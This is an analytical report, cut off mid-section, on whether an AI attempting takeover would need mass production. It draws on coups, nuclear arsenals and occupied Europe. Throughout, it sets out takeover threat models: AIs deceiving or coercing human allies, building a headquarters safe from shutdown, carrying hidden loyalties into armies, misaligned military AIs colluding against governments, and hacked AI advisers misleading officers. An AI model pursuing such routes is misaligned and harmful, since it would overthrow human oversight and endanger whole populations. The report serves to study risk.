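# Does an AI seeking power need efficient mass production?

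## The question and the two answers to it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AIs gain control that people can no longer reverse. Researchers who worry about it have mostly argued about how capable AI software will become, how soon, and whether its goals will match those of its builders. The timescales they discuss are now short. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to keep advanced AI in line with human interests, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk of a takeover within the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

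Manufacturing matters to this question because controlling people is partly a physical task. An AI that means to overpower an army needs weapons, and one that means to outlast its human operators needs chips, robots, spare parts and electricity. A plan for getting these things can look sound and still fail in production. One working drone is evidence of a good design, but a campaign might need thousands by a certain date, plus replacements for those the enemy shoots down. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Kaveh (2026) objects that writers of extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. Kaveh thinks these writers treat the world as a chess game, which the cleverer player wins whatever the moves, and overlook the work of moving materials.

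Pessimists about AI risk mostly think an AI seeking power would not need efficient mass production. They argue that crude or wasteful production might be enough, or that the weapons, machines and factories people have already built might be. Sceptics think it would need efficient mass production, and that making things is slow enough to give everyone else time to react.

### Yield, throughput, stock and flow

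Yield is the share of units started that come out usable. If a baker puts 100 loaves in the oven and 10 burn, the yield is 90%. Throughput is the number of units that a plant or machine processes in a given time, including the bad ones, so an oven that takes 100 loaves an hour has a throughput of 100 loaves an hour. A stock is a supply that already exists, such as tins in a kitchen cupboard, which the household can open tonight or a burglar can steal. A flow is a supply that has to keep coming, such as fresh bread for a household that lives on it. Existing warheads, chips and robots are stocks, while shells, spare parts and electricity are flows. The category can change with use. A missile in a depot is stock, but an army that fires missiles every day soon depends on the flow of new ones.

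A simple sum connects the four terms:

usable units = starting stock + (units started per month × yield × months)

Suppose a plant with no starting stock begins 1,000 units a month and ruins four out of five. Its yield is 20%, so after a year it has 1,000 × 0.2 × 12 = 2,400 usable units. A much better plant with a 90% yield begins only 250 a month, and after a year it has 250 × 0.9 × 12 = 2,700. The first plant makes nearly as many usable units as the second, even though it scraps 9,600 of the 12,000 it begins and the second scraps only 300 of 3,000. It makes up for its low yield by using far more machines, materials, energy or labour, which this report calls brute-force production.

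So higher volume can make up for low yield, provided that the inputs exist and the deadline allows. Sometimes neither condition holds. The most advanced chips need machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which only the Dutch company ASML makes. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* puts ASML's output at about 65 machines a year, with 12 to 18 months between order and delivery. Assembly alone takes four to five months, or seven to nine with installation inside the chip factory. Even if AI did all of ASML's design and planning, ASML's suppliers would still need time to grind optics and expand their plants. A chipmaker with a poor yield and one year left cannot solve the problem by ordering more EUV machines, and has to get more from the ones it already has.

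The sum also assumes that nobody is destroying the product. Suppose each plant's owner starts with 500 units and an enemy destroys 210 a month. The bad plant makes 200 good units a month, so its owner's force shrinks by 10 a month and has 380 units after a year. The good plant makes 225, so its owner's force grows to 680. The small difference in monthly output, which hardly showed in the yearly totals, now determines whether the force shrinks or grows.

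A further assumption is that the maker can tell good units from bad. A 20% yield is tolerable if a bench test can identify the one unit in five that works, but much less so if faults appear only in use, because the user then has to move, fuel and launch all five.

### The pessimist answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned against building superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at every kind of intellectual work. They address the question in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book about that danger. Part of their answer is that the number of AIs could grow quickly. They argue that the hard part is getting computers to do something at all, and that computers can do it at enormous scale soon afterward, as happened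 with calculators and speech recognition. A person takes decades to raise and train, whereas a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has. They estimate that around 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running in August 2025.

That reasoning is strong for software, because copying a file takes almost no resources. It does not apply to drones or power stations, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on it for them. They accept that new computers arrive only "at the speed of industry". Their guess is that an AI can "productively piggyback on human infrastructure" until it develops something better. It can run on people's computers and take control of industrial machines they have already installed. Existing robots can then build better robot factories, and so on until the AI no longer needs people. In the terms of the sum, the starting stock is the world's whole industrial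 base, so early output hardly matters.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this by pointing out that humans began naked on the savannah and built a technological civilisation, so something much cleverer with a better start should manage the same. The comparison is good evidence that bootstrapping is possible, but not that it would be fast. Humans took many thousands of years, and no established industrial power was trying to stop them.

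*Takeover Not Required*, a March 2025 essay in a MIRI series that presents its writers' own views rather than the institute's, goes a step further and argues that an AI would not need to seize power. Its central claim is that "humans will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically." The essay imagines two investment firms with equally good AI traders. One has a team examine every recommendation before acting on it, and the other just follows the AI. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades each day. In this scenario, cautious users lose to careless ones across the economy, and the most capable system ends up running much of it. Hospitals and power grids already depend on that system by the time anyone sees it as a threat.

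The essayist accepts that people could then physically switch the AI off, but doubts that they would agree to do it. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes in tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger to life, and the country settled for voluntarily dimming its lights for one minute. Agreement on a shutdown of several days, against a threat that half the public doubts, looks even harder to get. The example is a little unfair, as the essayist partly admits, because survival is a much stronger reason to turn off the power than a tribute.

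Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) gives the fullest account of how AIs without bodies might acquire physical means. By "defeat" Karnofsky means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The argument assumes AI with roughly human abilities, not superintelligence. Karnofsky supposes that such a system takes about 10^30 computing operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The operations used in training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computers that trained the system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

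These copies would then look for what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and factories safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies by deception, threats or honest promises, and have those allies rent the property so that on paper it belonged to people. They might also fool a company into thinking that its servers were doing the company's own work. Christiano made a similar point about allies in a lecture in Toronto. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano said an AI could play people with conflicting goals off against each other, and could leave the public unsure whether the AI, the government or a technology company was responsible.

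In Karnofsky's account, a headquarters at first needs only enough destructive power and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate today to attack many fairly small countries. That takes far less equipment than winning a war. Karnofsky lists three ways it could eventually win. It could build overwhelming amounts of military equipment, which the sceptics think is too hard. It could also disable or control other people's equipment through their computers, or develop extremely powerful weapons. Karnofsky's calculations cover only copies of the AI, with no figures for robots, drones or factories. Yudkowsky, Soares and the MIRI essayist give none either, which is a gap in the pessimist case.

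### The sceptical answer

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026), by a former company commander in the US military, is the best recent statement of the other side. Steckler grants that an AI might want to seize power and asks how it would beat an army. It could take control of existing weapons, build its own, induce military and political leaders not to fight, or combine these approaches. Steckler thinks the AI could overcome any single obstacle on these paths but would have trouble overcoming all of them.

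As a hypothetical example, if a plan has five independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 17% chance. A pessimist could reply that an AI with three separate plans of that quality has about a 42% chance that at least one succeeds. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, since an AI clever enough for one is probably clever enough for the next. However, a failed first attempt would alert everyone to the second. Multiplying probabilities therefore settles little unless we know what the steps are and how long each takes.

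The sceptics have a stronger case on time. Steckler argues that removing the physical bottlenecks would take a good while, during which the world would grow more alert to the danger. An attacker needs more drones than its opponents can deploy, and they are producing drones too. An attacker that starts with none and makes 200 usable drones a month would draw level in the tenth month with a defender that starts with 1,000 and adds 100 a month. But if the defender notices in the fourth month and raises its output to 250 a month, the attacker has 800 drones to the defender's 1,400 at that point and falls another 50 behind every month. The attacker's higher initial output does not let it catch up, because the defender has a stockpile and can expand production.

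Equipment also wears out, with or without an enemy. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. Every such robot may pass its factory tests, giving the factory a perfect yield, and the robots would still be nearly useless in bulk. Over the long run, the number of machines at work equals the number delivered each month multiplied by the number of months each one lasts. A plant that delivers 200 robots a month can keep 24,000 at work if they last ten years, but fewer than 50 if they last a week. Brute force can make up for bad yield much better than for bad durability, unless repair is quick and cheap.

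Together, these points make a serious case that the advantage goes to whoever produces reliably and soonest. The case is weak where it assumes that rivals notice and act. The MIRI essayist expects gridlock, and Christiano expects confusion. If they are right, the defender in the example above never raises its output, and the attacker's ten months are enough.

The short timescales in the current debate leave an AI little time to build new industry. If a takeover came within a year from now, the AI could hardly have built much, because a single chip-printing machine takes longer than that to arrive. It would have to rely almost entirely on existing stock and on factories already in operation. Sceptics can fairly say that this rules out many scenarios, though pessimists can fairly reply that they had the remaining ones in mind.

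### Four goals that need different amounts of production

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "takeover", which people use for achievements that have little in common on the factory floor.

Controlling one state may need almost no new production, because a coup succeeds when the existing army and police obey the new rulers or do not intervene. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) studies how a small group could use AI to seize a state. It points to AI workforces loyal to a leader, hidden loyalties inside AI systems, and exclusive access to the most capable systems, all of which are ways to gain command of existing forces. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR and Lee's opponent in the debate, expects the opportunity for such a takeover to grow. In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, she argues that police and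 armies will come to rely on AI to protect them from other people's AI, until a country's defence depends on it entirely.

Defeating all rival militaries is much harder and requires a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition before rivals can catch up or respond. The sum matters most here, because several industrial powers would be replacing their losses at once. Cotra describes a scenario in which the AI systems that run the American and Chinese militaries are both misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those of the people they serve. These systems might cooperate to disempower both governments, which would take two coups instead of a world war. Without such cooperation, the AI has to outproduce its enemies, disable their equipment or frighten them into standing down.

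Surviving without people involves no enemy, but it may require the most production of these goals. Cotra calls the necessary condition self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough machines and industry to maintain and expand themselves without human labour. The test in Planned Obsolescence is whether the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly dropped dead. They would have to repair the buildings and power stations that keep their chips running. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new sources of power. This goal depends entirely on continuing production, although the AIs might get by on salvaged machines for a time.

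Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty. They also disagree about how many people an AI would still need. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of people to help them. Lee thinks the number is closer to tens of millions, because someone has to be at the mine in Chile when the robot there gets stuck. Whether unreliable robots would be good enough depends on this number. Lee concedes that if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could use ones that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. That would take 52,000 repairs or replacements a year. Ten million bodies would take 520 million, and Cotra estimates that around 10,000 humanoid robots are currently made each year.

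Whether extinction is the most demanding goal depends on what the AI wants afterwards. As Cotra points out, an AI that intends to go on existing has to be self-sufficient before it kills the last person, so it needs all the industry required to survive alone. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that an AI that kills everyone without securing its own supply chain risks destroying itself, in a kind of murder-suicide. That is a poor route to lasting power, but an AI that did not care about its own survival would need only the production that the killing itself requires.

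Evidence about whether an AI could achieve one goal can therefore mislead about another. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still relying on people for essential physical work. So showing that robots cannot yet run a chip factory is a good argument that AIs could not survive without people, but a weak argument that they could not stage a coup.

### The questions for every case

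War and industry offer plenty of examples of producers who had to make difficult things in a hurry, some of them very wastefully. The same five questions apply to each, and to the proposals about AI:

1. What did the producer have to make, and what could it take from stock?
2. How many usable units did the goal require? A handful and a hundred thousand are different problems, even for the same machine.
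3. By when did it need them, counting the time to build the plant as well as the time to run it?
4. Against whom was it producing, and could that opponent see what was happening and respond?
5. Could it replace its losses, whether they came from enemy action or from ordinary wear?

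## Using weapons and armies that already exist

The simplest way around slow manufacturing is to use the weapons and armies governments already have. Nine countries have nuclear warheads and nearly every country has an army, so an AI that gained command of either would have a large force without building a factory. RAND, an American research organisation, has examined whether an AI could kill everyone by such means. Political scientists have spent decades studying how small groups seize whole countries using soldiers that others recruited and armed.

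### Are 12,000 warheads enough for extinction?

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer, a physical scientist, explains the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then looked for a counterexample by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, three dangers that people commonly regard as existential. They did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction, and they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

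Human extinction would be very hard to cause. Killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If 5,000 survivors are enough, an attacker would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity.

For nuclear war, the team generously assumed that the AI could launch all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, roughly one for every 670,000 people. Vermeer concludes that the explosions, radioactive fallout and nuclear winter (smoke from immense fires darkening and cooling the planet) would most likely still leave survivors. People live too far apart for the blasts to reach them all. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

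So the world's nuclear arsenals, the largest stock of destructive power in existence, are probably too small to cause extinction, and an attacker could hardly build more warheads after a war that had wrecked much of the industry that makes them. But extinction is an unusual use for warheads. Launching a warhead uses it up, while the threat to launch it can last for decades. Karnofsky's AI headquarters might need just a few, because it only has to make governments hesitate.

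The team did judge pandemics a plausible extinction threat, though an extremely difficult one for an AI to carry through.

An AI trying to wipe people out through climate change would need large-scale manufacturing. Vermeer argues that ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people would move to wherever they could still live, even the poles. But industry can also make far more potent greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave people nowhere to live. Vermeer points out that this is less than the mass of plastic people produce every year, but making it would still be a huge undertaking. To make 300 million tonnes in ten years, factories would have to produce about 82,000 tonnes a day, and the AI would have to hide all of it from international monitors.

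The plants could be as wasteful as their owner's resources allowed, so this is close to a pure case of brute-force production. The hard parts are producing enough and going ten years without anyone intervening. If Vermeer's estimate is right, the scenario is a counterexample to the team's hypothesis. Vermeer therefore reaches a milder conclusion than the hypothesis, that it would be very hard for an AI to cause extinction, but not impossible.

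The team also identified four things that an AI would need for such an attempt. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal and control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep going without human help, because some people would survive the collapse of society and the AI would have to go after them. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps by accident. The fourth requirement makes the production problem hard to avoid, because even an AI that began with stolen warheads would later have to hunt survivors with nobody left to run the power stations.

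### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about such dangers, answered RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The response objects that RAND gave no reason why an AI far cleverer than people would use only three methods that people have already thought of. This objection is fair, but it is impossible to test.

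The Observatory's better argument is that an AI could first gain control as conquerors do, then bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time. Conquerors seldom kill all their subjects, because they only have to show enough strength to end resistance. In 1940 the Netherlands, which had some 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country.

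The example makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is. The ratio leaves out the soldiers who died in the fighting, and the bombing frightened the Dutch as much as it did because a German army was already in the country. Germany needed that army and those bombers, but it did not need to use them up or have enough bombs to kill 9 million people.

A reader of the post *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objected that losing control does not make nuclear weapons deadlier, and that RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that might cause extinction. The reply was that a ruler can order some people to kill others, or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext, and that an AI ruler would be in no hurry.

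The Observatory's argument doesn't change RAND's physical finding, since 12,000 warheads couldn't kill everyone even after a takeover. But after a takeover, the AI would have no deadline and no opponent. With a century to spare, it could make the same 300 megatons of gas at about 8,200 tonnes a day, and if it controlled the monitors it would have nothing to hide. It could also make people maintain its machines for most of that time, so it could put off learning to manage without them. RAND's conclusion therefore holds against an AI that tries to exterminate a free and resisting humanity, but offers little reassurance about an AI that already rules.

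Everything then depends on how the AI gains control in the first place, which the Observatory only sketches. It suggests that an AI might manipulate the media, or steal money from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people with it, but admits that this is speculation. Military coups provide firmer evidence, because plotters have taken control of countries hundreds of times without manufacturing anything.

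### How a few battalions take a state

For the book *Seizing Power*, political scientist Naunihal Singh assembled data on 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. Singh defines a coup attempt as an explicit action by part of the state's own military, police or security forces to overthrow the government, which excludes civil wars, mercenary attacks and popular revolutions. An attempt succeeds if it displaces the government for at least a week and a substantively different one takes over (definitions quoted in Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*).

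By that standard, 238 of the attempts succeeded, or just over half. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares Singh's figures with those from five other datasets, including its own. These five cover different periods and use somewhat different definitions, and their success rates range from 40% to 51%.

This is a high success rate for a method that needs no new weapons, but plotters would not have an even chance in every country, because people attempt coups where they think they can win. In the interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Democracy Paradox, 2022), Singh says the vulnerable regimes are those that are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian, and that poverty and a history of coups add to the danger. Between 1950 and 2000, 80% of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one coup attempt. Long-established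 democracies such as France and well-organised autocracies such as China are much safer, though Singh says nobody knows quite why.

A minority of an army can defeat the rest in a coup if other officers join it because they expect it to win. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most officers interviewed about coup attempts in Ghana backed whichever side they expected to win, and said their political beliefs had little to do with the choice. Singh draws partly on 300 hours of these interviews to reject two other accounts of coups. One treats a coup as a small battle, which the faster and better organised side wins. The other treats it as a violent election, in which each side tries to persuade officers that its cause is just.

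Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so acts on a guess about what they will do. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the model comes from a standard game in which two players prefer different outcomes but would both rather make the same choice than different ones.

This can lead officers to support a coup they dislike. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a commander values being on the winning side at 2 if the government wins and at 1 if the rebels win, and values being on the losing side at 0. If p is the chance that the rebels win, joining them is worth p on average and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − p), so joining is better whenever p is above two-thirds. A commander who strongly prefers the government will still desert it if they believe the rebels have a 70% chance, and each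 desertion makes the rebels' victory more likely. If everyone in the same army, with the same weapons and preferences, starts out believing the chance is 30%, nobody deserts and the coup collapses.

Coup plotters therefore try to change what officers believe about one another. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, described the usual methods to Filan (2025) in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The rebels capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them. They occupy important buildings to make the announcement look true. Sometimes they gather the top commanders in a room, tell them that everyone has already agreed, and wait for somebody to object. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army could succeed this way even if most of the rest favoured the old government, as long as they didn't know that about each other.

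The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 shows that superior equipment may count for little. According to Orbach's account of Singh's analysis, the plotters commanded far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were leaving them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, called off the attack on the parliament, and lost.

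Coups also use up few soldiers and little equipment. Singh's interviewees said they were reluctant to sacrifice their soldiers in a lost cause or to fire on fellow soldiers, and both sides usually want to govern the country afterwards. The losing side tends to give up or flee. The ability to replace losses can decide a long war, but it hardly matters in a coup that may end in a day or two with most of the army's equipment undamaged.

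Critics think Singh overstates the importance of messages. Orbach notes that seven of the book's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that starting the data in 1950 leaves out revealing earlier attempts. In July 1944, German officers tried to overthrow the Nazi regime and assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them. Nobody believed this after learning that Hitler had survived their bomb. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers began to lean toward supporting them. That support disappeared when the emperor, whom the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down.

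Turkey's failed coup of 2016 is even harder for the theory to explain. The rebels took over a major television station and broadcast from it, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016) reproduces a passage in which Singh had argued that popular opinion makes no difference to coups, a claim that looks too strong after Turkey. These examples are still consistent with most of the coordination theory, because Hitler, the emperor and the crowds all mattered by changing what soldiers expected other soldiers to do.

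### Coups with the help of AI

In their report for the research institute Forethought, Davidson and colleagues consider human plotters such as a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company. They start from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, but loyal AI could replace them.

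Davidson and colleagues describe three ways to turn an army's own robots against the government. A head of state could insist that the robots put presidential orders above the law. An AI developer could give them a hidden loyalty that survives the army's tests. Or a group with far better hacking skills than anyone else could take over some of the robots and disable others, which would be easier if most of them ran on similar software. None of these methods requires the plotters to build weapons. In a fourth, a company or an official secretly builds a private army. Davidson and colleagues accept that raising an armed force is slow and conspicuous today, and expect this to change only when AI can do both the design and the manufacturing.

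A small share of the machines might be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson told Filan that it would be enough if 10% of the army's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A cautious designer might well program them to do nothing. This would remove a mature democracy's main protection against coups, which is that soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

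Armed forces in 2026 use AI to sift intelligence and suggest targets, but they are not close to replacing their soldiers with robots. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged that military AI was neither autonomous enough nor widespread enough for a hacker to stage a coup with it. Those systems followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping them within the law. Even if automation has moved quickly since then, anyone who attempted a coup now would have to win over human soldiers, or at least stop them from intervening.

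AI could also help convince officers that a coup has already succeeded. In one of the report's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A group of senior officials hacks it and uses it to tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. This works like announcing the coup from a captured radio station, except that each officer hears the news privately from an adviser they trust. The scenario needs no robots or new weapons, and it seems to depend less on technology that doesn't exist than any of the report's other military scenarios. Its weakness, as in Turkey, is that the president can still reach officers by phone.

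A head of state may not need the army at first. In an executive coup, an elected leader packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check on the leader's power remains, as happened over many years in Venezuela. Such leaders normally need thousands of willing helpers and a respectable justification to give them. Davidson thinks AI would reduce this need, because a leader could give the work to systems that are less likely to refuse. For surveillance, legal drafting and propaganda, these systems would be software, so the leader would not need a factory to produce them.

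An AI that wanted power for itself would have one advantage over a human plotter, because it could already be inside the systems it meant to take over. But it would have no rank, and Albrecht and colleagues find that coups by officers at the top of the military hierarchy are much more likely to succeed than coups from lower down. Soldiers might also find the claim that the whole army had agreed to obey a computer program as unconvincing as the German plotters' assurances were while Hitler was alive. An AI would probably do better behind a human leader whom soldiers could imagine obeying.

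That leader might not stay in charge. Davidson and colleagues warn that if people stage a coup with secretly misaligned AI systems, those systems may seize power themselves after the coup succeeds. A participant in an online discussion of their work argues that this could happen because a person who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI to carry it out and cannot easily use other people to keep it under control.

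### After the first week

Singh counts a coup as successful after seven days, and Albrecht and colleagues after ten. An AI takeover would have to be irreversible, which is far harder. In Burkina Faso, Lieutenant Colonel Damiba overthrew the president in January 2022, while protesters were accusing the government of failing to protect them from jihadist fighters. His coup showed that a group of officers could take the country, and eight months later other officers overthrew him, making much the same complaint.

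Other rulers have kept control of the army and still had to give up power. Davidson mentioned to Filan a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic regime because discontent was so widespread that people would no longer cooperate. The soldiers had the guns throughout, but they also needed everyone else to keep working, and guns were a poor means of making them do so.

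Davidson and colleagues reply that an AI-backed regime could defeat strikes and civil disobedience by replacing the strikers. This is plausible for office workers, but replacing miners, electricians and lorry drivers would take large numbers of robots and spare parts, so a regime that wanted to stop depending on people would still face the production problem. It could instead force or bribe enough people to keep working, as dictators have always done. Some dictatorships have lasted for decades that way. An AI might last longer, since it need not grow old and could watch its subjects more closely, but it would remain vulnerable to them as long as it needed their labour.

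A coup also gives control of only one country. Foreign governments can punish the new rulers, and after the Cold War they often suspended aid until an elected government returned. This pressure has weakened. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Singh counts six successful coups and three failed ones within twelve months and argues that norms against coups have eroded. Such penalties would also do less harm to a large, rich state.

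The harder obstacle is that an AI in command of one nuclear power would still face eight others. It could attempt coups in all nine countries, but if each had an even chance of success and the results were independent, all nine would succeed only about once in 500 attempts. The odds would be far worse than even in countries as stable as the United States or China. The chances would be better if several armies relied on the same AI or on AIs that cooperated, as in Cotra's scenario of misaligned systems in the American and Chinese militaries. A single failure of alignment or security could then affect several countries, and one successful coup would make the next more likely.

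Davidson and colleagues suggest that one coup might be enough if it happened in the country that led the world in AI. Very rapid progress could give that country extreme dominance over all others, and its new rulers could then effectively control the rest of the world. This is possible, but better software alone would not protect them from other countries' missiles. They would probably need to manufacture weapons and defences that rivals could not match, and eight other nuclear-armed governments could see them doing it.

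The coup would make that task much easier. The new regime would inherit its country's nuclear warheads, which would discourage anyone from attacking its factories, and it could order weapons openly through the existing defence industry. An AI that governed a nuclear power could take years over the task, while a rebel AI without a state might have only months before someone found and shut down its workshops.

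## Taking over other people's factories

An attacker without time to build an arms industry could take one over. A working factory already has machines, trained staff and regular suppliers, so seizing it saves years of construction. But force secures the machines more reliably than the staff or supplies, because workers can leave and suppliers can stop delivering. Germany tried this across most of Europe during the Second World War. Two current disputes, over a Ukrainian nuclear power station and a Dutch chipmaker, show more of what can go wrong.

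### Plunder and production in occupied Europe

Germany was a middle-sized country fighting the world's major powers, and it badly needed other countries' output. Between 1939 and 1944 its civilian workforce fell from 39 million to 29 million as the army took more men. In a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War*, the economic historian Hein Klemann calculates that the occupied countries had contributed 93.6 billion Reichsmarks by the end of 1944. Unpaid booty and forced labour bring the total to 118.2 billion, or 28.6% of the cost of Germany's war. Adam Tooze puts the share at 25% and Götz Aly at 70%, though Klemann regards Aly's book as closer to journalism than to scholarship.

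The 28.6% was a large gain for a country that had built none of these factories. But the occupied economies had together been roughly twice the size of Germany's in 1938, so occupied Europe would have paid for about two-thirds of the war if every economy had contributed in proportion to its size.

Part of the explanation is that Germany often seized coal, machine tools and workers when it would have done better to leave them in place and take a share of what they produced. Seizure was easy, since soldiers could start loading trains as soon as they arrived. But removing a lathe from a factory meant losing the parts it would have gone on making there. Removing workers did even more damage. From 1942 the Germans took young men from western Europe to work in Germany, and two more went into hiding for each one taken, so the local economy could lose three workers for every unwilling one Germany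 gained.

Germany's alternative was to leave the factories where they were and order goods from them. It paid firms in western Europe for these orders, so their owners had a reason to cooperate. The money came from the treasury or central bank of the occupied country, which in effect printed it, and the whole population paid through inflation. This worked well for about a year. Western European economies boomed from late 1940 until autumn 1941 and reached full employment for the first time since 1929. Dutch industry had substantially more capacity in 1945 than in 1940.

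By the end of 1944 western Europe had contributed 13 times as much per head as eastern Europe (1,170 Reichsmarks against 90), although its output per head had been only about twice as high before the war. The comparison isn't a clean test of the two policies, because armies fought back and forth across the east, taking what they needed and destroying what they could not carry, and the Nazis treated Slavs far more brutally than they treated the Dutch or Norwegians. The Nazis counted the Czechs as Slavs too, but they wanted Czech coal, steel and machinery, so they gave the Czechs higher rations than other occupied peoples and kept the factories going. The Czech lands contributed 1,019 Reichsmarks per head, nearly as much as the west.

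France was a great disappointment to Germany, contributing 955 Reichsmarks per head, against 1,667 from the Netherlands and 2,379 from Norway. French production of coal and raw materials had fallen, and the Nazi leadership would not send supplies that Germany also needed, which limited what even willing workers could produce. Klemann finds that sabotage by the French Resistance was not the reason for the low contribution. The more fanatical Nazis responded to the poor deliveries by pressing for the removal of more French workers, which reduced output further. Klemann estimates that if France had contributed at the Dutch rate, occupied Europe's share of the war's cost would have risen from 28.6% to 36%.

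### Does conquest pay?

The political scientist Peter Liberman finds that ruthless invaders can repress opposition and make a conquered industrial society work for them. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) examines the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of Germany's Ruhr district in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe. He disputes the view that a conquered modern nation resists so stubbornly that it costs more than it yields. In his account, development even helps the invaders, because it gives them more ways to apply pressure and gives the population more reason to collaborate. A city worker who depends on wages, ration cards and trains is easier to coerce than a farmer who grows their own food.

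Liberman measures success by "cumulativity", the extent to which a captured economy adds to the conqueror's own:

cumulativity = share of the captured economy's output that the conqueror extracts ÷ share of its own output that it mobilises

A conqueror that puts 60% of its own output into a war and extracts 30% of its victim's output has a cumulativity of 50% (30% divided by 60%). Liberman considers this a conservative general estimate. If he is right, a conquered country is worth at least half as much as a committed ally of the same size.

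Klemann's figures give a lower result for Germany. Occupied Europe paid 28.6% of the war's cost from economies twice Germany's size, or 14.3% for each Germany-sized economy. Germany paid the other 71.4%, so the cumulativity was about 20%. Western Europe's economies were together 86% of the size of Germany's and paid about 18% of the cost, not counting booty and forced labour, which gives a cumulativity of about 30%. These estimates are rough and probably too low, since they use the size of the economies in 1938 and Germany did not hold most of them for the whole war. They still suggest that a cumulativity of 50% was closer to what a sensible occupier might have achieved than to what the Nazis did.

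Liberman also argues that conquest failed to pay when the occupier cared more about strategic aims than economic gain, was unwilling to be ruthless, captured a society that was too poor, or had too little time to benefit from building up production. An AI that seized factories in a rich country might be ruthless enough, but if it expected to be fighting within months, it would struggle to build up production in time to benefit.

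### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in southern Ukraine on 4 March 2022, and Russia still holds it. Its six reactors could supply about 6,000 megawatts, but they produce no electricity. *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (Rostampour, 2026) describes all six as shut down and cold in September 2026. The station now consumes electricity, because its fuel still gives off heat and pumps have to keep it cool.

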